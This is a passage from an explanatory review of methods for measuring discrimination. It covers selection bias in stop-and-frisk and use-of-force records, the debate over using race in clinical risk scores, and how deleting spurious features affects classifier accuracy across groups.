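The sensitivity test allows for a yes-or-no factor that officers could see but did not record. This factor can up to triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of carrying a weapon, and it can have any prevalence in each racial group. Even with such a factor, Black and Hispanic pedestrians faced higher odds of a frisk than white pedestrians of equal risk, with or without adjustment for location.

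To justify the limit of three, the researchers deleted 20 recorded circumstances from the synthetic data and checked that the test's range still included the true disparity. This check assumes that unrecorded clues are about as informative as recorded ones. A glimpse of a gun handle would raise the odds of a weapon far more than threefold, but such glimpses could overturn the result only if they were fairly common and differed by race.

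Jung and colleagues later developed a test with one setting, the average distance between estimated and true risk. The test searches for the largest and smallest disparities compatible with that distance, and requires the average risk of searched people in each group to match the share of them found with weapons. When only about 2 per cent of people carry weapons, an average error of one percentage point is large.

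### What equal risk leaves out

The main analysis assumes that finding weapons is the only legitimate reason for a frisk and that every weapon matters equally. A police department could answer that a gun near a school matters more than one elsewhere, or that frisks deter crime in some neighbourhoods. To address this objection, the researchers added controls for precinct and type of location, which lowered the Hispanic figure to 1.6 and left the black figure at 2.0. But location is only partly related to any such purpose, so controlling for it can reintroduce included-variable bias. The lower Hispanic figure could reflect a justified policy, or the added controls could be hiding a disparity.

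The risk estimates also depend on officers frisking people, finding any weapons and recording them. If officers frisked white people less thoroughly, the model would underestimate white people's risk of carrying a weapon. It would then match them with black and Hispanic people who were less likely to be armed, and the comparison would understate the disparity. If officers instead missed more weapons on black and Hispanic people, the comparison would overstate it.

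There is no record of whether people who were never frisked carried weapons, so the model assigns them the same rate as frisked people with the same recorded details. If officers chose whom to frisk partly because of suspicious answers to their questions, the people they did not frisk probably carried weapons less often than the model estimates.

A single race coefficient can also hide differences between levels of risk. Officers frisked black and Hispanic people more often than white people at every level, so the main finding does not depend on how the levels are averaged. But they frisked Hispanic people more often than black people at low risk, and black people more often at high risk. The comparison between these two groups therefore depends on the weight given to each level.

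### When only stops reach the records

The lower weapon rate among black and Hispanic pedestrians suggests that officers stopped them on weaker evidence. If so, race affected who entered the data. Risk-adjusted regression can still describe how officers treated the people they stopped, but it leaves out the burden of the stops themselves. This selection is a more serious problem for a study of whether race causes officers to use force.

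An officer's decision to stop someone can depend on both the person's race and how suspicious the situation looks, and suspicion also affects the use of force. The stop is then a collider, and because police records contain only stops, an analyst who uses them has already adjusted for it before running any regression.

Suppose officers encounter 100 white people and 100 people from minorities. In each group, 20 people are in serious situations, 20 are in ambiguous ones and 60 are in unremarkable ones. Officers stop everyone in the serious situations but only minorities in the ambiguous ones.

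| Situation | White: stops | White: uses of force | Minority: stops | Minority: uses of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 20 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Ambiguous | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Unremarkable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Officers use force 14 times against minorities and 10 times against white people. But the records show force in 35 per cent of minority stops and 50 per cent of white stops, so officers seem to be harsher on white people. Harmless stops in ambiguous situations lower the minority rate. Recording how serious each situation was would reveal the 10-point gap in serious situations. The ambiguous situations include no white stops, so the two groups can't be compared there, which is a failure of overlap.

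Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, generalise this argument. They divide encounters into those in which the officer would stop anyone, those in which the officer would stop only a minority civilian, and those in which the officer would stop nobody. They assume that stops of white people only are so rare that one can ignore them. Let ρ be the share of minority stops that would not have happened to a white person. Then, among minority stops,

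effect of race on force = recorded gap + ρ × rate of force in white stops.

The correction is needed because officers would not have stopped a white person in those discriminatory cases, so that person would have faced no force. The recorded gap is calculated as if that person would have faced force as often as the white people whom officers did stop. In the example, ρ is one half and the recorded gap is −15 points, so the effect is −15 + 0.5 × 50 = 10 points. This matches the table, where 4 of the 14 uses of force in 40 minority stops would not have happened to white people.

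The bias therefore makes the estimate too low whenever officers discriminate in stops and use any force against white people. It remains even if the analyst has recorded everything needed to make race as good as random across encounters. The formula assumes that this condition holds and that every use of force is recorded. To extend the result to the average over all recorded stops, including those of white people, Knox and colleagues also assume that force is at least as likely in stops officers would make regardless of race as in discriminatory ones.

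They applied the correction to a 2019 study by the economist Roland Fryer, who had reported racial bias in lower-level force but none in police shootings. The New York records from 2003 to 2013 contain about five million stops and 779,894 uses of force against black and Hispanic people. With Fryer's approach, about 75,000 of these uses of force, or 10 per cent, would not have happened if the person had been white. The correction raises that estimate to about 307,000, or 39 per cent. For handcuffing, the estimate rises from 10,000 to about 56,000.

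The size of the correction depends on ρ, which stop records can't determine because they are compatible with almost any value. Knox and colleagues took their value from a 2007 study by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, which compared stops with earlier arrests by race and type of crime. By their calculation, the study implies that 32 per cent of stops of black people were discriminatory. As a check, they used a later finding that 3.8 per cent of stops of white suspects turned up evidence of the suspected crime, compared with 2.5 per cent of similar stops of black suspects. If non-discriminatory stops of black people turned up evidence as often as stops of white people, then at most 2.5/3.8, or 66 per cent, of stops of black people were non-discriminatory, and at least 34 per cent were discriminatory.

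The agreement is encouraging, but both figures come from the same department's records and depend on a measure of how white and black suspects would differ without discrimination. Arrest rates may reflect discrimination too, which is why Knox and colleagues regard their value of ρ as conservative. The correction is proportional to ρ, so at a value of 0.1 the discriminatory share of force would be about 19 per cent, still nearly twice the uncorrected estimate. I trust the direction of the bias more than the figure of 39 per cent.

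Researchers would not need to guess ρ if they knew how many people of each race officers encountered. They could then multiply the rate of force among stops by the share of encounters that led to a stop. In the example this gives 35 × 0.40 = 14 per cent for minorities and 50 × 0.20 = 10 per cent for white people, which are the true rates. Knox and colleagues suggest collecting these counts from highway cameras and matching them to records of traffic stops. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) also concludes that the analysis needs the total number of encounters with drivers whom officers perceive as minorities.

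### Judging a later decision on its own

Gaebler and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020), are more optimistic about existing records. They argue that a study can still estimate an important kind of discrimination if it carefully defines what it is estimating and accounts for the order of events. For example, a prosecutor decides whether to charge people whom the police have arrested. The arrest may have been discriminatory, but it happened before the prosecutor knew anything about the suspect. Restricting the data to arrested people therefore does not adjust for something that the prosecutor's own reaction to race caused.

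This approach requires ignorability, meaning that among people with the same recorded details who reached the later decision, race is unrelated to anything else that would affect how the decision maker treats them. If officers in the earlier example also stop 10 white people in ambiguous situations and use force against one of them, the rate of force across all stops becomes 37 per cent for white people and 35 per cent for minorities. Among stops of equal seriousness, the gap is 10 points in serious situations and zero in ambiguous ones. Averaged over the minority stops, the effect of race on force after a stop is 5 points. Adjusting for seriousness corrects the error without any count of the people whom officers let pass.

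The correction fails if officers stopped those 10 white people because they looked threatening in a way nobody recorded. Those 10 would then be more dangerous than the 20 minority civilians stopped in ambiguous situations, and the comparison would again understate discrimination. Knox and colleagues consider this likely because an officer's suspicion and sense of threat, which officers' own reports record poorly, affect both the stop and the use of force.

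Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are trying to estimate different things. In the original version of the example, race accounts for four uses of force, two from harsher treatment in serious situations and two from stops that would never have happened to white people. A study of the decision to use force would leave out the second pair even with perfect data, because it takes the stop as given. Gaebler and colleagues are right that discrimination in an earlier decision does not invalidate every study of a later one. Their condition is most plausible when the decision maker works from a written file that the analyst can also read. An officer in the street has no such file, and decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force within moments of each other, so the objection by Knox and colleagues seems to me stronger for police force.

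Both approaches need race to be as good as random at some point. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix, 2026), the most recent work on the New York data, tests that assumption for encounters. It first sets a level of discrimination in stops, as Knox and colleagues do. It then lets the odds that an encounter involves a minority civilian differ between encounters in the same patrol context by up to a factor Γ, where Γ = 1 means race is as good as random.

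Differences in where officers patrol can create a racial disparity in force even if no officer treats people differently by race. Suppose two officers each make 100 stops in the same precinct. One uses force in 20 per cent of stops and works on streets where 60 per cent of the people stopped are from minorities. The other uses force in 10 per cent of stops and works on streets where that share is 40 per cent. Together they use force against 16 per cent of the minority people they stop and 14 per cent of the white people. In this example, Γ is 2.25.

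Leavitt and colleagues find a substantial racial disparity in force at plausible levels of discrimination in stops, which supports the claim that uncorrected records conceal one. But small departures from Γ = 1 would undermine the conclusion that officers' discrimination in using force causes the disparity. Census data show that most patrol areas are varied enough to make such departures possible, but the analysis does not settle whether they occur. Correcting for selection into the records therefore leaves a disparity whose cause is still uncertain, and a precise estimate of ρ would not resolve that.

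### Fairness constraints that hold covariates fixed

Developers sometimes train a decision system under a conditional parity constraint, which requires equal decision rates across groups for people who share certain characteristics. Choosing those characteristics raises the same problem as choosing controls in a regression. In the Griggs model, Duke Power's rule satisfies the constraint if the chosen characteristics are experience and diploma, but violates it if experience is the only one.

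A long list of controls can make the constraint meaningless, even though it may seem stricter. Any system that does not take race as an input treats people with identical inputs identically. If the developer holds all of those inputs fixed, the system satisfies the constraint automatically, however heavily it relies on diplomas or furtive movements.

Imposing the constraint on selected records can do more direct harm. In the first policing example, officers use force in 35 per cent of minority stops and 50 per cent of white stops. Raising the minority rate to 50 per cent would satisfy the constraint by making the recorded rates equal, but it would widen the real disparity. In the same mix of situations, officers would use force 20 times against minorities, up from 14, and still 10 times against white people.

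Holding only estimated risk fixed avoids the problem of irrelevant characteristics, provided the estimates are sound and the developer has chosen the right goal. A rule of frisking everyone above a certain risk and nobody below it satisfies this constraint. New York's officers were far from following such a rule, frisking more than 40 per cent of even the lowest-risk people they stopped. By concentrating on high-risk people, they could have recovered as many weapons with far fewer frisks, and would have spared many black and Hispanic pedestrians in particular. The constraint alone would not ensure this, because a department could also satisfy it by frisking everyone it stopped.

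## Race in clinical risk scores: when leaving it out hurts and when putting it in hurts

Jung and colleagues included race when they estimated who was carrying a weapon. Doctors have argued for years about whether medical estimates should include it too. In medicine, "race adjustment" means adding race to a formula. Removing race is also a kind of adjustment, because people who favor it are also trying to stop race from distorting the result.

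The best-known case is the estimation of kidney function. Laboratories use the level of creatinine, a by-product of muscle breakdown, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. Until 2021, the standard US formulas raised this estimate by around 16 to 21 per cent for Black patients, according to *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026). American patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their estimated function falls to 20 millilitres per minute. The same blood result that produced an estimate of 18 for a White patient produced one of about 21 for a Black patient, which was too high to qualify.

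Doctors also compared Black patients' lung tests with a lower norm, because Black people's measured lung function is on average 12 to 15 per cent lower at the same age, sex and height. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025) traces this difference through earlier studies. Critics replied that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology, and that race terms make sick Black patients look healthier than they are. The physician LaShyra Nolen makes this case in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) and blames the kidney term for delayed transplants. Defenders of race terms argue that groups differ in average risk, whatever the reason, and that a formula without race will therefore be wrong for some patients.

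Studies disagree about whether kidney function formulas are more accurate without race. A 2022 review, *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, found that removing the race term from one of the main formulas reduced bias in 10 of 11 studies of Black adults, but only two of those 10 studies were American.

In one study, removing race from the formula for estimating kidney function seemed to help because of how the researchers selected patients. They included only people whose directly measured kidney function was below 45. Someone with a measurement of 40 and an estimate of 50 enters that group, while someone with a measurement of 50 and an estimate of 40 does not, so any imperfect formula will seem to overestimate kidney function. *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates* (2021) showed the same overestimate among non-Black patients,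 whose estimates don't include a race adjustment. Among Black patients selected by their estimate instead, the formula with race had no bias. Laboratories can avoid having to choose whether to include race by measuring cystatin C, a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024) found no association between race and the accuracy of estimates based on cystatin C.

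The dispute over lung function tests is partly about what counts as normal. If pollution or poor medical care has lowered a group's average lung function, giving that group a separate norm is over-adjustment, because it hides the damage. Using one norm for everyone increases the number of Black people classed as having restricted lungs by nearly 40 per cent, according to *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023). *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (2025), a later single-centre study, compared Black patients classed as abnormal only by the common norm with those classed as abnormal by both norms. Lung function changed over time in much the same way in the two groups, which suggests that the separate norm had been hiding real disease.

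### When a family history is less informative

Kidney and lung formulas use race to interpret a measurement, while risk scores use it to help predict an outcome. Race can improve a prediction by indicating how reliable the other inputs are. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) tests this idea on colorectal cancer, using data from 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69 per cent of them Black, who reported whether a parent or sibling had ever had the disease. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history (5.9 against 8.4 per cent) and more likely not to know (7.2 against 4.4 per cent), although they developed the cancer slightly more often.

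White participants who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of developing the cancer within ten years as White participants who did not. Among Black participants the odds ratio was 0.98, so a reported history had essentially no predictive value. A race-blind model has to use one odds ratio for everyone, which here was 1.26. Adding race to the model changed the odds ratio for family history to 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. In the new model, Black participants without a reported history also had 1.38 times the odds of similar White participants.

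The race-blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race corrected most of this error. It also raised the proportion of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent. For comparison, the cancer rates in the paper imply that about 72 per cent of the people who developed the disease were Black.

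Among Black participants, adding the race term raised the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of accuracy, only from 0.608 to 0.611. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who develops the disease than to a random person who does not. The race term raises the scores of nearly all Black participants by the same amount, so it hardly changes their order. An AUC calculated within one group depends only on that order, so it can't show that the whole group's scores are too low.

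Poor records can produce this kind of error even when a disease works identically in both groups. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and in each, 200 of every 1,000 people have a family history of the disease, which raises their risk from 5 to 10 per cent. Clinics record every family history in one group but only half in the other. In the badly recorded group, the 900 people with no recorded history include 100 who have one, so their average risk is 5.6 per cent. A race-blind model predicts 5.3 per cent for everyone without a recorded history, which is too low for these 900 people and too high for their counterparts in the well-recorded group, whose risk is 5 per cent.

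However, missing records can't explain the whole difference that Zink and colleagues found. Suppose every reported family history was correct and having one multiplied everyone's odds by 1.74. Nearly half of the Black participants without a reported history would need to have one for the Black odds ratio to fall even to 1.29, the top of its confidence interval. Mistaken reports about relatives' illnesses may contribute, and the researchers acknowledge that such errors could weaken the relationship.

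The higher Black share of the top half also comes mainly from the odds ratio of 1.38. This is because few participants reported a family history, and the change in that term lowers the scores of Black participants who did. Zink and colleagues attribute the 1.38 to several causes, including unequal access to screening and care. Race can improve the prediction even if no one knows how much each cause matters. But if clinics used better family histories instead of race, they would probably keep only part of the improvement.

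### Predicting whether cancer returns

Adding race can also shift errors from one group to another. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) used the records of 4,230 patients who had surgery at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system. The cancer returned within three years in 13.8 per cent of Black patients and 9.5 per cent of White patients. The researchers compared a model without race with one that included it and let its effect vary with the stage of the cancer.

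They first checked calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together, so they are too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. For Black patients the slope was 1.51 without race and 1.09 with it.

They then assumed that doctors would intensively follow up anyone with a predicted risk above 5 per cent. The table gives the percentage of recurrences each model would miss and the percentage of patients without a recurrence whom it would flag.

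| Patients | Missed, no race | Missed, with race | False alarms, no race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1 | 7.9 | 69.1 | 64.1 |
| Black | 8.3 | 7.0 | 65.0 | 74.9 |
| Hispanic | 12.0 | 9.2 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0 | 1.6 | 64.4 | 81.9 |
| All | 7.2 | 7.3 | 68.2 | 69.9 |

Adding race did not reduce the total number of missed recurrences. It raised minority patients' scores, so the model missed fewer of their recurrences, and lowered White patients' scores, so it missed more of theirs. Only about 76 Black patients had a recurrence, so the fall in their miss rate from 8.3 to 7.0 per cent is about one patient.

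Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures, and the gaps between groups in calibration and missed recurrences narrowed. The case for including race is weaker when considering only the results for Black patients. Their AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.76, and their net benefit, which weighs recurrences caught against false alarms, fell from 72.5 to 70.9 per cent of the maximum.

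### Predicting a hospital's decisions

A doctor's opinion of a patient may affect whether a tumour is found, but not whether it develops. Hospital admission depends much more directly on a human decision. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) used 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department to train neural networks to predict whether a patient would be admitted. The networks used information that staff record on arrival, such as age, vital signs, urgency and main complaint. One version also used the patient's race.

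Overall AUC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it. But sensitivity, the share of admitted patients the model correctly flagged, fell from 0.535 to 0.432 for Black patients and from 0.489 to 0.389 for Hispanic patients. For White patients it rose from 0.647 to 0.654.

Although sensitivity fell, adding race made the model slightly more accurate in the validation data, from 78.6 to 78.8 per cent for Black patients and from 79.6 to 80.4 per cent for Hispanic patients. The model with race missed about 735 more of the Black patients whom the hospital admitted, but it wrongly flagged about 774 fewer of those it sent home. The hospital had admitted 43 per cent of White patients, 29 per cent of Black patients and 25 per cent of Hispanic patients. A model that uses race gives lower scores to groups with lower admission rates, so fewer of their members reach the cut-off. Sensitivity for those groups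 would therefore fall even if every admission decision had been correct.

Licoppe and colleagues can't tell why the hospital admitted fewer Black and Hispanic patients, because their data contain no separate measure of who needed a bed. The models account for age and urgency, but the data lack full medical histories, contain little about income and insurance, and don't show whether a patient refused to stay. Bias among clinicians could also explain the gap, and the paper cites evidence of it, including a finding that clinicians recognise pain earlier in White patients. Researchers could look at deaths and return visits among patients the hospital sent home, though this would have some of the same problems as tests for discrimination in police searches.

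Adding race to a risk score does harm when recorded outcomes differ between groups because of unequal decisions. Suppose two groups are the same size and 40 of every 100 patients in each need a bed, but doctors admit all 40 in one group and only 30 in the other. A model with race predicts admission rates of 40 and 30 per cent, so it understates the undertreated group's need by 10 percentage points. A model without race predicts 35 per cent for both groups, which halves that error but understates the other group's need by 5 points.

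A little algebra covers both this case and the cancer study. Compare patients from the two groups who have the same recorded details. Let *d* be how much greater the need of the second group really is, *b* how far the label understates that group's need, and *w* the second group's share of these patients. Predictions for the second group are then too low by

with race: b,

without race: (1 − w)d + wb.

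If neither *d* nor *b* is negative, leaving race out gives the second group a smaller error than including it whenever *b* is larger than *d*, whatever the group sizes. But we can observe only *d* − *b*, the difference in recorded outcomes. In the colorectal cancer data that difference is positive, so *d* is larger than *b*. Adding race therefore helped Black participants even if doctors missed some of their cancers.

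In the Boston data, the difference is negative. If Black and Hispanic patients needed a bed at least as often as White patients with the same recorded details, the label must understate their need by more than any real difference in need, and adding race makes their predictions worse. If they needed a bed less often, adding race could be right. We can't tell from admission records which is true.

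Removing race from a model does not fix a biased label. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a widely used algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients even though it did not use race. It predicted the cost of care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. In such a case, choosing a better outcome to predict matters more than whether the model includes race.

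### Whether a better prediction helps the patient

*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), by the economist Charles Manski, gives the decision-theoretic argument for including race in risk scores. For a clinician choosing the best care for each patient, race is just another variable that may help predict disease. Suppose that treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 5 per cent, and that two equal-sized groups with the same test results have risks of 10 and 2 per cent. A race-free formula gives everyone a risk of 6 per cent, so the clinician also treats the low-risk group, for whom the harms outweigh the benefits. With race in the formula, the clinician can treat only the group that benefits. If race is uninformative, including it in a correct formula changes nothing.

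Critics have asked for a plausible causal mechanism before doctors accept a race correction. Manski answers that prediction does not require one. Similarly, birth weight can predict infant deaths without being a suitable control in a study of smoking. He takes more seriously the objection that many patients find the use of race offensive or fear that doctors will misuse it, but thinks giving up accuracy for this reason would be a serious mistake. His argument requires the predicted probabilities to be right for the outcome that matters to the patient. If the model is trained on a biased label, they are not, and a clinician who uses race can make worse decisions.

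Even when the condition holds, the benefit of including race may be small. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, removed race from established risk formulas for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer by averaging over it. The new formulas were badly calibrated for some groups, but at least 95 per cent of people would have received the same recommendation as from the originals.

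The remaining people mostly had risks near the threshold, where the choice of whether to treat matters least. Doctors recommend statins, which lower cholesterol, above a ten-year risk of 7.5 per cent. If benefits and harms balance at that risk, failing to treat someone with a risk of 8.5 per cent loses only a hundredth of the benefit of treating a person who would otherwise develop the disease. For heart disease, including race added the equivalent of treating 2 such people per 10,000, compared with 388 from using the race-free formula instead of treating nobody. Coots and colleagues assumed that the original formulas were correct, so their results estimate the benefit of including race under favourable conditions.

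When treatment is scarce, the threshold depends on supply and can be far from the point where benefits and harms balance. If only the riskiest quarter of people could get statins, including race would add about 80 per 10,000 for Black patients. In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) distinguish the ethics of rationing from those of ordinary medical choices. A patient deciding whether to take a statin wants an accurate estimate, whether it is high or low. But everyone waiting for a kidney wants a higher place on the list, and a race term that moves one patient up moves another down. Including race is therefore easiest to defend when treatment isn't scarce, which is also when Coots and colleagues found that it adds least.

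Sometimes developers can replace race with clinical information. UTICalc, a calculator for urinary infections in young children with fever, originally used race to help decide who needed a catheter. In 2022 its developers replaced race with the duration of the fever and any previous infection. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, found that the new version detected infections at more similar rates in Black and other children. It changed the recommendation for 34 of 112 Black children, in 27 cases from no catheter to a catheter. Yet the expected value of the decisions, calculated from the costs of care, was almost unchanged at 0.950, so replacing race neither worsened nor improved overall outcomes measurably.

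### Current practice

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes American medicine's continued move away from race-based formulas. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single lung-function norm for all races. In March 2026 the main US heart associations replaced their older risk formula, which used race, with a set of equations called PREVENT. Besides dropping race, PREVENT's developers used data from 6 million patients and added information such as kidney health and postcode.

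Adoption is still uneven. Durham (2025) reported that some hospitals' lung tests still made it harder for Black patients to join the transplant list. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have differed in how they adopted the 2021 race-free kidney formula. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) joined pharmacy organisations in urging the formula's use in medication decisions.

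Transplant programmes have also tried to restore the waiting time that Black patients lost under the old formula. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, more than 21,000 candidates gained time between January 2023 and June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years, and the policy led to about 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. However, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) reports that only 109 of 274 eligible patients at one hospital received additional time, and that 104 lacked the laboratory records needed to claim it.

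The old formula can also affect new models through their training data. Hospitals used its results when assessing patients for heart transplants, and *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation* (2026) warns that models trained on those records may reproduce the bias. Withholding race from such a model would not remove the effect of the race term, because the recorded kidney values were calculated with it.

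## Toxic comments and celebrity photos: deleting a spurious feature from a classifier

Race can improve a medical risk score when it carries information that the other inputs lack. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) showed that deleting a spurious feature can make a model less accurate even when the other inputs are enough to determine the label. A spurious feature is an input that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. For example, a photo classifier may learn to use the background to tell a camel from a cow, even though the animal itself is enough.

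Researchers already knew of two ways that removing a spurious feature could make a classifier worse. If the remaining inputs are noisy, even the best possible model may need the spurious feature. And removing all trace of the feature from a network's internal representation can also remove useful information. Khani and Liang built a setting that excludes both explanations, where the harm comes from how a learning algorithm chooses among the many rules that fit its training data.

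### One training example

Suppose the true rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a fixed number. Since z₁ and z₂ determine s, s adds no information. The training set is a single example with z = (1, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2. Because z₂ is zero in this example, the data contain no evidence about its weight.

Countless rules fit one example. Khani and Liang assume that the learner picks the rule with the smallest sum of squared weights, because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards such solutions. Without s, the learner gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0, for a sum of 4. With s available, it can lower the sum to 2 by giving z₁ and s a weight of 1 each. Since s contains αz₂, this second rule amounts to

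z₁ + (z₁ + αz₂) = 2z₁ + αz₂.

The model with s therefore implicitly gives z₂ a weight of α, while the model without s gives it 0. Both weights are default guesses, because neither model has learned anything about z₂. The true weight is 2, so deleting s hurts whenever α is closer to 2 than 0 is, meaning anywhere between 0 and 4. For a new case with z = (0, 1), the right answer is 2 and the model without s predicts 0. If α is 3, the model with s predicts 3, which is closer. If α is −2, it predicts −2, which is farther away, so deletion helps.

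Deleting s can help one group and hurt another. With a third feature added, let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, with z = (1, 0, 0) as the training point. The model with s implicitly gives z₂ its correct weight of 2 but z₃ a weight of −2. Deleting s sets both weights to zero, which hurts a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps one whose members differ mainly in z₃. (The paper's prose reverses these two groups, but its weights give this result.) If z₂ and z₃ are uncorrelated with mean zero, deletion raises a group's error only when the variance of z₂ is more than three times that of z₃.

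Khani and Liang's general condition compares the kinds of variation in the training data with the kinds missing from it. Deleting the spurious feature s hurts a group if two things hold. First, s and the target must be related with the same sign in the unseen variation as in the seen variation, counting each unseen kind by how much it occurs in that group. Second, the learner must have given s less than twice the weight that would suit the group best, because at exactly twice that weight the model overshoots by as much as it would undershoot with a weight of zero.

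### Why balanced data are not enough

A common alternative to deletion is to balance the data, for instance by collecting equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments for each identity term. But a learner can still put weight on a spurious feature unrelated to the label in the training data, because the weight also depends on the other features.

Suppose there are four training examples in which the label and s are each +1 or −1. They agree in two examples and disagree in two, so the data are perfectly balanced. Each example also has its own genuine feature, with strength 1 where s disagrees with the label and strength ½ where it agrees. Fitting a faint feature takes a large weight, which the learner can partly avoid by using s. Khani and Liang's formula then gives s a weight of

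(4 + 4 − 1 − 1) / (1 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 6/11, or about 0.55.

Whether this weight helps on new data depends on features that the four examples do not contain. Khani and Liang prove that, unless the target is a multiple of s, no condition on the values of s and the target alone can guarantee that deleting s will help. This holds even if those values are identical in the training and test data.

### What deletion did to trained classifiers

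Khani and Liang tested the idea on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 labelled photos to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a label recording whether the person wore earrings. To delete this feature, they withheld the label from the network but left the photo unchanged. The figures are averages over 50 runs.

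| People in the photo | Share of photos (%) | Accuracy with earring label (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Only earrings | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Only lipstick | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

In about two thirds of the celebrity photos, the person wears both lipstick and earrings or neither. Deleting the spurious feature lowered accuracy for this group and raised it for people who wear only one of the two. Because the first group is larger, average accuracy fell by a point, even though accuracy for people with only earrings rose by 26 points.

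The other main test used Wikipedia comments that human raters had marked as toxic or harmless. Replacing 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", with a placeholder lowered the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on 500 comments from 90.1 to 89.0 per cent. The share of toxic comments caught differed between identity terms by up to 70.1 percentage points before the replacement and up to 28.4 points after it. For harmless comments, the largest gap in accuracy between terms shrank from 20.5 to 1.8 points.

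Accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, but accuracy on toxic comments containing the word fell by 40. The gaps therefore probably narrowed partly because the classifier missed toxic comments that it had previously caught only because of that word.

The fall in average accuracy is also hard to interpret, because some labels were biased. Raters had marked the phrase "username is gay" as toxic, so a classifier that ignored the word "gay" could correctly rate the phrase as non-toxic and be scored as wrong. In other cases the deletion removed real information, since some comments are toxic when they are about one group but not when they are about another. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a more selective approach for chatbots. A language model judges whether an identity term in the user's question affects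 the correct answer, and masks the term only if it does not.

Deletion did make the classifiers much more robust to changes in the spurious feature. Khani and Liang measured this by counting an answer as correct only if it stayed correct for every value of the feature. On CelebA, this accuracy was 66.7 per cent with the earring label and 82.5 per cent without it. On toxic comments, it was 74.9 per cent with the identity terms and 89.0 per cent without them. The loss in ordinary accuracy therefore matters most if the feature will keep its old relation to the label when people use the classifier, and a loss of one point on average is minor compared with the gain in robustness if that relation may change.

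### More data and unlabelled data

The accuracy gap shrinks as the training set grows. Khani and Liang showed this with pairs of handwritten digits. The task was to name the left digit, and the spurious feature was the right digit's label, which matched the left's in 90 per cent of pairs. With 1,000 labelled pairs, deleting this feature lowered accuracy from 92.7 to 92.1 per cent, although the two digits shared no pixels. Larger training sets contained more kinds of variation, so the network's defaults mattered less.

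Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, give a reason to doubt that data alone will always remove a model's reliance on the spurious feature. They study linear regression in which the label depends only on the genuine features and noise. With more examples than features and no penalty on large weights, the model does not rely on the spurious feature on average. But engineers usually add such a penalty to lower test error, and the penalty that minimises ordinary test error leaves some reliance. Bombari and Mondelli also prove, for a simplified kind of network, that a model with far more parameters than examples behaves as if it had a penalty even when its designers set none. A small ordinary network showed the same pattern in their experiments.

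Khani and Liang's own repair uses unlabelled data. An engineer trains a model that uses s, has it predict labels for a large unlabelled collection, and then trains a new model without s on both the original labels and the predicted ones. In the one-example case, suppose the unlabelled collection contains z = (0, 1). The old model predicts α for it. The new model has to fit both this prediction and the original example, so it gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of α. It now matches the old model's predictions without using s.

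This procedure, called self-training, reproduces both the good and the bad guesses of the old model. If α is −2, the new model also gives z₂ a weight of −2. In the digit experiment, self-training brought average accuracy back to 92.7 per cent but lost most of deletion's gain on pairs with different digits. Deletion had raised accuracy on those pairs from 53.4 to 64.1 per cent, and self-training lowered it to 56.7.

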